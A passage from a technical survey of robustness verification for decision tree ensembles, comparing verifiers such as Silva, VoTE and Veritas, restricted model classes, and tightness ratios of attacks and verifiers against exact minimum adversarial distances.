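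Chen and colleagues point out that the method works for any region that is a box, so the radius can differ between features. To test whether one feature can flip the prediction by itself, a user could let it take any value and hold the others fixed. In the three-tree model, x1 cannot flip the prediction by itself, because with x2 fixed at 0.5 the three possible sums are −0.5, −3 and −0.5. The plain sum would not show this because it again combines the +1.5 leaves of trees A and B.

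They applied this to single pixels in MNIST images. For many pixels, the verifier proved that no value could change the prediction. In the ordinary model, some pixels had much smaller certified ranges than any pixel in the robustly trained model. This suggests that the ordinary model is more sensitive to those pixels but does not prove it, because a small lower bound can also come from a loose overestimate.

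The proof about pairwise overlap requires the region within ε of x0 to be a box, so it does not apply in L1 or L2. With two features, the region is a diamond in L1 and a disc in L2. In the three-tree model with an L1 radius of 0.25, tree A's +1.5 leaf is at distance 0.1 from the input and tree C's upper leaf is at distance 0.2, so both overlap the region. The two leaves also overlap each other. But reaching both requires changing x1 by 0.1 and x2 by more than 0.2, a total L1 distance of more than 0.3, which is outside the region.

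Wang and colleagues extend the method with two changes. They select the leaves by their distance from x0 in the chosen norm, and after forming a clique, they calculate the distance from x0 to its box and discard the clique if that distance exceeds ε. Without this check, the certificates would still be valid, but the bound would stay below r* even after the verifier had merged all the trees. In the example, the bound would never exceed 0.2, while r* in L1 is 0.3.

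The check solves this problem only within a group. Across groups, the verifier adds each group's largest value, which lets every group use the whole budget. When A and B form one group and C the other, the first group reaches 0.5 at a distance of 0.1 and the second reaches +1.5 at just over 0.2. At a radius just above 0.2, the verifier adds these to get +2, although reaching both values at once takes an L1 distance of more than 0.3. It therefore certifies a radius of 0.2 in every norm, which is exact in L∞ but only two-thirds of r* in L1.

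The experiments show little of this loosening. Wang and colleagues compared their verifier with the exact program in L1 on five models with 20 trees each, measuring the share of test inputs that each method failed to certify as correct. The results were identical on four models. On the fifth, which separates handwritten 2s from 6s, the share was 8.8% for their verifier and 8.6% for the exact program. Their verifier was two to eight times faster. But they used two levels of merging with groups of three, which left only three groups of up to nine trees each. A model with hundreds of trees would have many more groups, each with its own full budget.

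### Even single tests are hard when features share a budget

A decision stump is a tree with only one test. For an ensemble of stumps, the sum splits into a separate part for each feature. In L∞, a verifier can find the worst value of each feature separately and add up the results, which gives v* exactly in polynomial time. L0 is also easy, because the verifier can calculate how much each feature can change the sum and pick the features with the largest effects.

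Wang and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete in L1, L2 and every other norm between these two easy cases. They encode the knapsack problem, which is to decide whether some selection of items reaches a given total value without exceeding a given total weight, as an ensemble of stumps. In L1, each item becomes a stump on its own feature. Crossing the stump's threshold adds the item's weight to the distance and moves the ensemble's sum towards the other class by the item's value. Deciding whether an adversarial example exists within the radius then requires solving the knapsack problem.

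For these norms, they give an incomplete verifier that divides the budget into small steps. It goes through the features one by one and stores, for each number of steps, the worst score an attacker could reach with that much of the budget. Crossing a threshold may take a fraction of a step, so the verifier rounds the budget used on each feature down to a whole number of steps. The certificates remain valid because this rounding can only let the attacker exceed the true budget slightly.

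On five models with 20 stumps each, the rounding raised the share of inputs that the verifier failed to certify in L1 by at most 0.1 percentage points over the exact result, and the verifier ran 40 to 120 times faster than the exact program.

### Splitting the region instead of merging the trees

Merging considers more trees together over the whole region. A verifier can also keep the simple sum and divide the region into smaller boxes, on which the sum is more accurate. Silva, the verifier that Ranzato and Zanella (2020) present in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, works this way.

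Abstract interpretation comes from program analysis. Instead of running a program on one input, it runs the program on a simple description of a whole set of inputs, and the result describes a set that is certain to contain every possible output. Silva describes inputs by boxes and outputs by one interval of scores for each class. With two classes, this works as follows:

1. Calculate the smallest and largest sum that the trees could give on the box.
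2. If both have the original sign, the box is safe. If both have the opposite sign, every input in the box is an adversarial example, and the verifier stops.
3. Otherwise, split the box along the leaves of one tree and repeat with the next tree.

In the three-tree model at L∞ radius 0.25, the initial bounds on the sum over the whole region are −3 and +4.5. Silva splits the region along tree A, which separates out the inputs with x1 at most 0.4. Tree B always gives −1 on this part, and the sum lies between −0.5 and +2, which is still inconclusive. Tree B does not split this part further, but tree C does. The piece with x2 above 0.7 has a sum of exactly +2, so Silva returns it as a box of adversarial examples.

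At radius 0.15, a single split along tree A is enough for a certificate, because the largest possible sum on each piece is −0.5. Splitting helps only where the bound is inconclusive, so the method can leave the rest of the region unsplit, whereas merging treats all groups alike.

After the last tree, each remaining box lies in one leaf of every tree, so the sum computed for it is exact. Ranzato and Zanella prove that the method is sound and complete as long as the descriptions can represent every test in the trees without loss. Boxes do this for tests on single features. For tests on a sum or difference of two features, Ranzato and Zanella recommend octagons, which can also record limits on such sums and differences.

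The published pseudocode for Silva contains a slip in the splitting step. It replaces a box with the full boxes of the leaves that it reaches, but the conditions that Ranzato and Zanella state for the step require the intersections of those leaf boxes with the original box. Without the intersections, the new boxes could extend outside the region and undo earlier splits.

VoTE follows a similar procedure. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021) describes a separate property checker that returns "Pass", "Fail" or "Unsure" for each box. If the result is "Unsure", VoTE splits the box along the leaves of a tree it has not used yet. It finishes one piece before starting the next, so its memory use grows only linearly with the number of trees. Silva first examines the box that seems most likely to contain a counterexample, so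 it has to keep the others in memory.

### Time, memory and unsolved inputs

Each team has published a comparison that favours its own verifier. Ranzato and Zanella found Silva 1.7 times faster than VoTE on a random forest with 50 trees of depth 10 and 6.6 times faster on a boosted model with 100 trees. However, they ran Silva on newly trained models and compared its results with VoTE's on other models with the same settings. The shares of robust images differed by up to 3.6 percentage points, and they could not explain the difference.

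Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani later ran both verifiers on the same models, which Ranzato and Zanella had trained. When both solved the same number of images, they found the same number of robust ones, so the earlier disagreement probably came from the models. The test used MNIST images whose pixels could change by one of 255 brightness levels, with a limit of 60 seconds per image and a single processor core:

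| Model | Silva: time | VoTE: time | Silva: memory | VoTE: memory | Silva: unsolved | VoTE: unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 25 trees, depth 10 | 51 s | 21 s | 4,479 MB | 96 MB | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest, 50 trees, depth 10 | 6,664 s | 4,101 s | 51,344 MB | 127 MB | 33 | 20 |
| Random forest, 75 trees, depth 5 | 9,710 s | 7,860 s | 51,328 MB | 68 MB | 91 | 84 |
| Boosted, 100 trees, depth 10 | 136 s | 83 s | 9,591 MB | 155 MB | 0 | 0 |
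| Boosted, 150 trees, depth 10 | 7,745 s | 6,795 s | 34,589 MB | 231 MB | 73 | 68 |

The difference in memory is much larger than the difference in speed. VoTE's lower memory use also makes it easier to run in parallel. With 32 cores, VoTE verified the 75-tree forest 26.5 times faster, although 11 more images reached the time limit.

These times are for a change of about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a larger radius, the perturbed input can reach more leaves, so the verifier has more boxes to split. Chen and colleagues' verifier certified an average radius of 0.253 on a robustly trained MNIST model in 12.6 seconds per image, but the times are not directly comparable because that verifier can leave some cases undecided and the models and machines were different.

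A complete verifier can leave inputs unsolved when it has a time limit, and each unsolved input adds to the uncertainty about how many inputs are robust. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Silva left 168 MNIST images unsolved even with 100 GB of memory, so the share of robust images was known only to within plus or minus 2 percentage points.

A few inputs can take much longer to verify than the rest. On a boosted model with 25 trees of depth 7, trained on measurements from electric motors, Silva needed less than 30 seconds each for 99.79% of the 10,000 test inputs, but up to 23 minutes for the hardest.

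### Attackers and classes that do not fit the pattern

Silva handles only L∞. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020) criticises this restriction as unrealistic and proposes a verifier for more general attackers. The verifier translates the tree and the attacker's possible changes into a program without loops, then analyses it by abstract interpretation. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), this approach extends to ensembles but, unlike VoTE and Silva, is not complete for them.

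Verifiers can also lose precision on models with more than two classes. Suppose a tree has two reachable leaves, with scores of 0.5 and 0.4 for two classes in one leaf and 0.3 and 0.2 in the other. The first class leads by 0.1 in both leaves, but its interval of 0.3 to 0.5 overlaps the second class's interval of 0.2 to 0.4, so Silva cannot rule out the second class without splitting the box. Chen and colleagues avoid this by subtracting one class's scores from the other's before looking for the worst case.

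Comparing two classes at a time can show that a rival class scores higher than the original one, but a third class may score higher than both. The prediction changes either way, so r* is unaffected. However, the comparison can give the wrong answer about whether an input can be assigned to one particular class.

Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024), in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, show that a naive reduction to two-class problems can produce incorrect results, and propose an approximate verifier that handles several classes directly. Matsunaga and Yoshimura (2024), in *Formal Verification and Summarization of Results for Tree Ensemble Models*, instead check exhaustively whether a model has the required properties, then summarise the results for the user.

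## Exact answers without the general program: two-sided search and restricted models

Running an attack and a verifier separately can leave a wide gap between r̄ and r̲. The mixed-integer program closes the gap by branch and bound, but this took most of an hour per input on the HIGGS model. A search designed for trees can often close the gap sooner by tightening both bounds as it runs. A developer can also train a model whose structure makes exact verification fast, though such a model is usually somewhat less accurate.

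### Veritas: extending the most promising combination

Veritas, the verifier by Devos and colleagues that can also serve as an attack, searches for v*, the largest sum that any input within the radius can reach. It builds leaf tuples one tree at a time:

1. Delete every leaf that no input within the radius can reach, and start a list that contains only the empty tuple.
2. Score each partial tuple on the list. The score is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far plus an optimistic estimate for the remaining trees. For each of these trees, the estimate uses the largest leaf value whose box overlaps the box of the partial tuple.
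3. Remove the tuple with the highest score from the list. If it has a leaf from every tree, stop, because its sum is v*.
4. Otherwise, extend it with every leaf of the next tree that overlaps its box, add the results to the list and return to step 2.

This is a version of A*, a standard search algorithm. The estimate is never too low, because it covers every leaf that could later join the tuple. So when a complete tuple has the highest score, no other tuple on the list can lead to a larger sum, and the answer is exact.

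In the three-tree model at L∞ radius 0.25, tree C can output −1 or +1.5, and trees A and B can reach both of their leaves. The search produces these tuples:

| Leaves chosen | Sum so far | Estimate for the rest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 | 4.5 |
| A at +1.5 | 1.5 | −1 + 1.5 | 2 |
| A at −1 | −1 | 1.5 + 1.5 | 2 |
| A at +1.5, B at −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| A at +1.5, B at −1, C at −1 | −0.5 | none | −0.5 |
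| A at +1.5, B at −1, C at +1.5 | 2 | none | 2 |

The last tuple is complete and no tuple on the list has a higher score, so v* = 2. The last tuple's box contains adversarial examples. If the search breaks ties in favor of the longer tuple, it never extends the tuple with tree A at −1.

At radius 0.2, tree C can only output −1. The empty tuple scores +2, but both of its extensions score −0.5, so one step certifies the radius. Starting with tree C takes two steps. The merging and best-path bounds could fail here when trees A and B were not adjacent. Veritas avoids this because it checks each remaining leaf against all the leaves chosen so far when computing its estimate.

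### What an interrupted search returns

The highest score on the list is an upper bound on v* throughout the search. If it falls below zero, the search has certified the radius and can stop, even if no tuple is complete.

A lower bound on v* requires a complete tuple, which the plain search may take a long time to reach. Veritas therefore also uses a variant that multiplies the optimistic estimate by a weight w between 0 and 1, which favours longer tuples and so completes one sooner. The complete tuple's box contains real inputs, so the tuple's sum is a valid lower bound on v*. If the sum is positive, the box contains adversarial examples. After completing a tuple, Veritas can raise w and continue from the same list.

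Devos and colleagues also state that v* is at most the sum found divided by w. This bound fails for negative sums. If the search finds a sum of −0.5 with w = 0.5, the bound would be −1, which is lower than the sum already reached. Adding a constant to all leaf values so that none is negative makes the bound valid, and the total added across the trees can be subtracted from it afterwards.

A binary search over the radius turns bounds on v* into bounds on r*. Each certified radius raises r̲, and each adversarial example lowers r̄. In the 2020 version of their paper, Devos and colleagues ran 1,260 such searches on a boosted MNIST model with 50 trees of depth 5. The goal of each was to find the smallest change that would make a chosen wrong digit score higher than the predicted one. Veritas proved its answer optimal in 99% of the searches. Pixel values in this experiment were whole numbers, so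 the two bounds only had to narrow the answer to a single whole number.

### Speed and tightness

The published version from 2021 compares Veritas with the merging verifier and the mixed-integer program on seven boosted models. The models have the same numbers of trees and the same depths as those of Chen and colleagues, but Devos and colleagues tuned the learning rates themselves. The bounds below are averages in L∞, as a share of the exact r*:

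| Dataset | Merging: bound | Veritas: bound | Merging: time | Veritas: time | Exact program: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 56.9% | 99.2% | 2.88 s | 0.505 s | 37.3 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.8% | 90.8% | 0.253 s | 6.47 s | 85.2 s |
| HIGGS | 46.3% | 88.1% | 2.87 s | 1.45 s | 2,640 s |
| ijcnn1 | 90% | 99.5% | 2.82 s | 0.33 s | 9.31 s |
| MNIST | 83.5% | 85.5% | 4.26 s | 2.21 s | 30.2 s |
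| webspam | 68.5% | 94.7% | 1.17 s | 1.34 s | 36.2 s |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 91.7% | 95.1% | 0.071 s | 1.6 s | 0.66 s |

Veritas gave the tighter bound on all seven models, with the largest gains on covtype and HIGGS. But on Fashion-MNIST it took about 25 times as long as merging for an improvement of four percentage points. On the 2-versus-6 model, the exact program was faster than Veritas even though the model has 1,000 trees, and Devos and colleagues could not explain why.

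Veritas also makes it easier to choose how much time to spend on a tighter bound. On ten covtype inputs, merging took 0.43 seconds on average with two levels and 11 seconds with three, and it ran out of its 8 GB of memory with four. No setting gives a running time between 0.43 and 11 seconds, whereas Veritas can stop at any point. It never used more than 150 MB in these experiments.

The mixed-integer solver also maintains two bounds, but they stayed far apart until just before it finished. Its runs took 114 hours in total, and stopping each run once the lower bound reached 80% of the upper bound would have saved only 12 minutes. Veritas took 2.7 hours in total, and 82% of its answers were within 20% of the optimum.

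Problems over larger regions are harder. The 2020 version tests Veritas on 2,160 random problems for each of four datasets. Each problem is to maximise the output of a model with 25 to 500 trees under random limits on the features. Within 30 seconds, Veritas found the exact maximum three to five times as often as merging. When it did not find the maximum, the gap between its bounds was usually at most half of the upper bound, although on HIGGS this held for only 69% of the problems. In the worst case, Veritas takes time exponential in the number of trees.

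### Verification with logical formulas

Exact verification can also use a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) presents VeriGB, a tool that writes each tree as a list of alternatives. Tree A becomes "x1 ≤ 0.4 and a = 1.5, or x1 > 0.4 and a = −1". Further conditions add up the outputs, keep every feature within ε of its original value and require a different prediction. A solution is an adversarial example, and a proof that none exists is a certificate. VeriGB saves time by deleting leaves outside the radius and checking the classes in parallel. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) addresses broader questions, such as which predictions are possible for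 a partly described input. SMT solvers are flexible but can be slow, as Z3 was in Chandra and colleagues' search for glitches.

Exact tools can still give wrong answers because of bugs. *Formal Verification of Machine Learning Models* compared Silva and VoTE, found that they reported different robustness for some models, and discovered bugs in both. Running two independently written tools on the same model is therefore a useful check.

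### A single tree

Verification is hard for an ensemble because the leaves of different trees can combine in many ways. In a single tree, each leaf has one box and one prediction, so r* is the distance to the nearest leaf with a different prediction. For example, if tree C were the whole model, the prediction at (0.5, 0.5) would be negative and the nearest positive leaf would be the upper one, so r* would be 0.2 in every norm except L0.

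Computing every box and its distance separately takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. Chen and colleagues reduce this to time proportional to the number of nodes by updating the distance on the way down the tree, since each test changes the interval of only one feature. Using a single tree loses any accuracy that the other trees would have added.

### Stumps: one feature at a time

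An ensemble of decision stumps (trees with a single test) is easy to verify in L∞ because its output is a sum of one term per feature, and L∞ limits each feature's perturbation separately.

The three-tree model also splits this way because each tree tests only one feature, although tree C tests its feature twice. At radius 0.25, trees A and B together output 0.5, −2 or 0.5 as x1 increases, so their maximum is 0.5. Tree C's maximum is 1.5, so v* = 2. Adding the three trees' separate maxima would give 4.5.

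*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* finds the worst value of a feature by sorting the thresholds within the radius and updating the sum at each one in order. Sorting takes the most time, so an exact answer for T stumps takes time proportional to T log T per input. The same idea can be used to find minimal adversarial examples.

Stump ensembles lose accuracy because they are sums of one-feature functions and cannot represent interactions, such as a feature that matters only when another is large. The table compares them with trees of depth 4. For the robustly trained models, the second number is the exact share of test inputs that the model misclassifies, either as given or after some perturbation within the radius.

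| Dataset | L∞ radius | Ordinary stumps: error | Ordinary trees: error | Robust stumps: error / worst case | Robust trees: error / worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 2.9% | 0.7% | 5.1% / 10.9% | 0.7% / 6.6% |
| diabetes | 0.05 | 24.7% | 22.7% | 27.3% / 31.8% | 27.3% / 35.7% |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 4.7% | 3.4% | 11.2% / 22.6% | 6.9% / 21.3% |
| MNIST, 1 against 5 | 0.3 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.7% / 3.6% | 0.2% / 1.3% |
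| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.3 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 3.0% / 9.2% | 0.7% / 3.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, sandals against sneakers | 0.1 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 5.7% / 10.8% | 3.6% / 8.0% |
| Traffic signs, 100 limit against roadworks | 0.031 | 1.1% | 0.9% | 2.0% / 6.7% | 2.6% / 4.7% |
| Traffic signs, 30 limit against 70 | 0.031 | 11.3% | 14.2% | 12.9% / 27.6% | 13.8% / 20.9% |

With ordinary training, stumps were at most 2.2 percentage points less accurate than trees, and they were more accurate on one pair of traffic signs. With robust training, they were up to 4.4 points less accurate, and their worst-case error was higher than that of trees on every dataset except diabetes.

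A model that is easy to verify can still be fragile. The ordinary stumps for telling 2 from 6, for example, had a worst-case error of 99.9%. The fast method also does not work for the L1 or L2 norms, where verifying stumps is NP-complete.

### Large-spread ensembles: keeping thresholds apart

An ensemble whose trees each test several features can still be easy to verify if an attacker can't affect two trees through the same feature. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* calls an ensemble "large-spread" for radius k if, for every feature, thresholds in different trees are more than 2k apart. Thresholds within one tree can be any distance apart. If a change of at most k moves a feature across a threshold in one tree, every other tree's thresholds for that feature are more than k from the original value, so the attacker can't cross them.

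The three-tree model is large-spread only for radii below 0.1, because trees A and B split x1 at 0.4 and 0.6. Moving tree B's threshold to 0.95 would extend this to radii below 0.275. At radius 0.25, the plain sum of the trees' worst leaf values would then be 1.5 − 1 + 1.5 = 2, and the input reaches it when x1 falls to 0.4 and x2 rises just above 0.7. The plain sum is exact for any large-spread ensemble in L∞ because the trees' worst leaves never conflict, and verification takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

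The original method covered forests in which each tree casts one vote. In the other norms, an attacker can use the perturbation budget on the trees that need the smallest changes to flip. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to boosted models, where choosing which changes to make is harder because trees contribute different amounts. In one of the paper's examples, a change of 1 in the first feature raises a tree's output by 0.1, while a change of 5 in the second raises it by 0.6. The better choice depends on how much the attacker can change the other trees' outputs with the remaining budget.

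This is a version of the knapsack problem in which the attacker may choose at most one leaf per tree. Calzavara and colleagues solve it with a table whose entry for i trees and budget q is the largest shift in the sum that an attacker can cause through those trees within that budget. For each new tree, the verifier considers leaving the tree's output unchanged or choosing a leaf that uses c of the budget, which adds that leaf's effect to the entry for i − 1 trees and budget q − c. It keeps the largest result. The input is robust if the largest shift within the full budget does not flip the prediction.

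The table requires whole-number costs. In L1 and L2, the verifier multiplies the distances (squared in L2) by a power of ten, so the table grows tenfold with each extra decimal place. The running time is therefore pseudo-polynomial, meaning polynomial in the budget's value but not in its number of digits. Rounding costs down and the budget up keeps the table small. The verifier may then reject some robust inputs, but it never certifies a non-robust one.

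Calzavara and colleagues prove that exact verification of large-spread boosted models remains NP-hard in every Lp norm with a finite whole-number p. They include L0, which is hard to reconcile with their own algorithm. An L0 cost is a number of features, so the budget never needs to exceed the number of features in the model. The algorithm's table therefore has polynomial size and can be filled in polynomial time.

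### What the spacing costs

To train such a model, Calzavara and colleagues modified LightGBM, a library for boosted trees. Once a tree has split a feature at some threshold, later trees cannot split that feature at a threshold too close to it. Training can therefore run out of usable thresholds and end early.

Ordinary and large-spread models were tuned separately on three two-class tasks: T-shirts against dresses from Fashion-MNIST, 2 against 6 from MNIST, and webspam. Under L∞, both had the same accuracy to two decimal places, at 0.97, 0.99 and 0.99. Under L0 and L1, the large-spread models lost at most 0.01 on Fashion-MNIST, nothing on MNIST and up to 0.03 on webspam. L0 is especially restrictive because a changed feature can move any distance, so no two trees may share a feature. The older voting models lost more accuracy, scoring 0.85 on webspam at radius 0.0006, compared with 0.97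 for the boosted version.

These L∞ results are for small radii, at most 0.03 on MNIST and 0.0008 on webspam. If features range from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.03 lets up to 17 trees split on the same feature. At 0.3, the radius used in the stump experiments on MNIST, at most two trees could, and the loss of accuracy would probably be larger.

In return, the verifier can give an exact result for every test input. On webspam at radius 0.0008, 96% of inputs were correctly classified and robust. For the ordinary model, Silva could only bound the share between 61% and 97%, because it often exceeded its limit of 10 seconds per input.

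Calzavara and colleagues also timed verification of 500 inputs on pairs of models with the same number of trees and nodes. At the largest L∞ radius on Fashion-MNIST, their verifier took 4 seconds on the large-spread model, while Silva took 3,448 seconds on the ordinary one. On MNIST, the two verifiers were equally fast at two radii, and at the third Silva took 1 second and theirs took 13, so ordinary models are not always slow to verify.

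### Few features

Chen and colleagues prove a polynomial limit on running time for a fixed number of features, without restricting the trees. This is compatible with the NP-completeness proof because the 3-SAT translation uses one feature per variable, so a fixed number of features can encode only instances that a computer can solve quickly by trying every assignment.

The limit, (2Kn)^d for K trees with n leaves each and d features, rises steeply with d. For 100 trees with 8 leaves each, it is about 4.1 billion with three features and about 10^16 with five. Removing features until the guarantee is useful would make most models much less accurate.

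Restricting the attacker instead of the model also helps, without reducing accuracy, because features that cannot change do not count towards d. On one of the spam datasets that Calzavara and colleagues use, earlier researchers judged only 4 of the 25 features easy for an attacker to alter. Four features still give a limit of 6.6 trillion for the 100 trees, but only thresholds within the radius matter. Ten such thresholds per feature would divide the region into at most 14,641 cells, and running the model once in each cell would give an exact answer.

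## Judging a method by its ratio to the exact minimum

A large upper bound r̄ can come from a robust model or from a poor search, and the number alone does not show which.

Zhang and colleagues' MNIST results include an extreme case, in which an attack's distances rank the ordinary and robustly trained models in the wrong order. Robust training raised the average exact minimum L∞ distance from 0.014 to 0.270, making the model about 19 times more robust. But the average distance found by RBA-Appr, the attack that considers only boxes around training points, fell from 0.983 to 0.690.

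The tightness ratio is a bound divided by the exact minimum r* for the same model, input and norm. It separates the quality of the search from the robustness of the model. The ratio is at least 1 for an attack (r̄/r*) and at most 1 for a verifier (r̲/r*). RBA-Appr's ratio was about 70 on the ordinary MNIST model and 2.6 on the robust one, so most of the distance it found on the ordinary model came from poor searching.

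In the three-tree example, where r* is 0.2 in L∞, the crude attack has a ratio of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 and the crude verifier has a ratio of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Inverting the verifier's ratio makes the two errors comparable. The verifier was off by a factor of 2 and the attack by a factor of 1.5.

The same adversarial example can have a different ratio in another norm. The attack's example, (0.5, 0.2), changes only one feature, so its distance is 0.3 in L1, L2 and L∞. The minimum distance is 0.3 in L1 and about 0.224 in L2, so the ratio is 1 in L1 and about 1.34 in L2.

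Dividing by r* does not change the ranking of attacks run on the same input, because they all have the same divisor. But it does show how much the best attack could still improve.

### How close attacks come

On the ordinary MNIST model, Zhang and colleagues report L∞ ratios of 2.07 for LT-Attack, 4 for Cube, 8.36 for HopSkipJump and 13.93 for SignOPT. The table gives ratios for their other ordinary boosted models, calculated from the published average distances.

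| Dataset | LT-Attack | Cube | HopSkipJump | SignOPT | RBA-Appr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 1.06 | 2.39 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| diabetes | 1.05 | 1.43 | 1.39 | 1.48 | 2.02 |
| ijcnn1 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.39 |
| covtype | 1.14 | 1.29 | 2.64 | 1.68 | 3.07 |
| HIGGS | 1.00 | 1.25 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 24.8 |
| webspam | 1.25 | 3.75 | 28.8 | 16.3 | 63.8 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 1.49 | 2.20 | 4.26 | 7.38 | 14.8 |
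| Fashion-MNIST | 2.15 | 2.92 | 5.00 | 11.9 | 46.7 |
| MNIST | 2.07 | 4.00 | 8.36 | 13.9 | 70.2 |

LT-Attack has the lowest ratio on every model, but its ratio varies between models. Its three highest ratios are all on image models, which have 784 features. The other attacks vary even more. SignOPT is within 16% of the minimum on breast-cancer but at 16 times the minimum on webspam, so quoting one ratio for an attack without naming the model would be misleading.

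Norms and training methods matter too. These are LT-Attack's ratios on the six datasets with the largest differences:

| Dataset | Ordinary, L∞ | Ordinary, L2 | Ordinary, L1 | Robust, L∞ | Robust, L1 | Forest, L∞ | Forest, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.07 | 1.67 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 2.33 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.15 | 1.49 | 1.44 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 1.49 | 1.34 | 1.38 | 1.06 | 1.55 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
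| webspam | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.13 | 1.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| covtype | 1.14 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HIGGS | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.00 |

On breast-cancer, diabetes and ijcnn1, none of these ratios exceeds 1.14. The highest L∞ ratio for a robustly trained model is 1.43, on a tenth dataset, which contains production-line measurements from Bosch.

LT-Attack comes close to the minimum on random forests, even large ones. The MNIST forest has 400 trees of depth 8, as many trees as the boosted model uses for a pair of classes. LT-Attack's L∞ ratio on it is still only 1.11, so a model's size is a poor guide to the ratio.

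Robust training improved the MNIST ratio in L∞ from 2.07 to 1.07 but worsened it in L1 from 1.65 to 2.33, so a good ratio in one norm is not evidence of a good ratio in another.

A method's ratio can fall even as its absolute error grows. LT-Attack overshot the L∞ minimum by an average of 0.015 on the ordinary MNIST model (0.029 against 0.014) and by 0.020 on the robust one (0.290 against 0.270). Its ratio was lower on the robust model because the minimum there was much larger. Someone who needs to know whether a model withstands a change of a fixed size may care more about the absolute error.

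### How close verifiers come

Chen and colleagues published the corresponding L∞ ratios for their verifier. In the "sum" columns, the verifier adds up the largest value from each group of merged trees. In the "path" columns, it also uses the overlaps between neighbouring groups.

| Dataset | Ordinary, sum | Ordinary, path | Robust, sum | Robust, path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
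| covtype | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| diabetes | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| HIGGS | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| MNIST | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| webspam | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The plain sum over groups gives ratios from 0.66 to 1.00 on ordinary models. The linear relaxation of the exact program gives ratios of only about 0.13 to 0.31 on the same models.

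Verifiers are much looser in the other norms. Zhang and colleagues ran Chen and colleagues' verifier and its extension by Wang and colleagues on the same boosted models. For MNIST, the results were:

| Model and norm | Average lower bound | Average r* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary, L2 | 0.013 | 0.043 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary, L1 | 0.013 | 0.207 | 0.06 |
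| Robust, L∞ | 0.255 | 0.278 | 0.92 |
| Robust, L2 | 0.273 | 0.701 | 0.39 |
| Robust, L1 | 0.270 | 1.72 | 0.16 |

The minimum rises steeply from L∞ to L1, but the lower bound barely changes. A change is never smaller in L1 or L2 than in L∞, so a certificate for radius 0.011 in L∞ also holds in the other two norms without further calculation. The separate L1 and L2 calculations raised the ordinary model's average bound by only about 0.002.

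This effect is expected when a verifier splits a large model into many groups of trees and each group can use the whole budget.

### Rounding

Both papers appear to have calculated their ratios from rounded averages, because every printed L∞ ratio for the ordinary models equals the quotient of the two rounded averages beside it. Rounding has little effect on the ratio when a distance is around 0.235, but it can have a large effect when the distance is around 0.001.

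LT-Attack's ratio of 1.00 on HIGGS is 0.004 divided by 0.004. A printed 0.004 can stand for anything from 0.0035 to 0.0045, so the quotient can be as low as 0.0035/0.0045 = 0.78 or as high as 0.0045/0.0035 = 1.29. The same calculation gives these ranges for other results:

| Method and model | Rounded averages | Printed ratio | Range that rounding allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| LT-Attack, breast-cancer | 0.235 / 0.222 | 1.06 | 1.05 to 1.06 |
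| LT-Attack, MNIST | 0.029 / 0.014 | 2.07 | 1.97 to 2.19 |
| LT-Attack, HIGGS | 0.004 / 0.004 | 1.00 | 0.78 to 1.29 |
| LT-Attack, webspam | 0.001 / 0.0008 | 1.25 | 0.59 to 2.00 |
| Verifier, MNIST | 0.011 / 0.011 | 1.00 | 0.91 to 1.10 |
| Verifier, webspam | 0.0005 / 0.00076 | 0.66 | 0.59 to 0.73 |

An attack's ratio can't be below 1 on the same inputs, so the webspam range narrows to between 1 and 2. LT-Attack could be exact on that model or off by as much as a factor of two.

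The HIGGS result is probably not exact either, because the attack without its random shifts typically stopped 23 trees away from the optimal leaf tuple.

Dividing before rounding would remove the problem.

### Averages of ratios and ratios of averages

The published ratios for tree ensembles are calculated by dividing one average by another, which generally gives a different number from averaging each input's ratio.

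Suppose an attack runs on two inputs. For the first, r* = 0.01 and the attack finds a distance of 0.03, a ratio of 3. For the second, r* = 0.29 and the attack also finds 0.29, a ratio of 1. The average ratio is 2, but the attack's average distance is 0.16 and the average r* is 0.15, a ratio of only 1.07.

The quotient is a weighted average of the individual ratios, in which each input's weight is its own r*:

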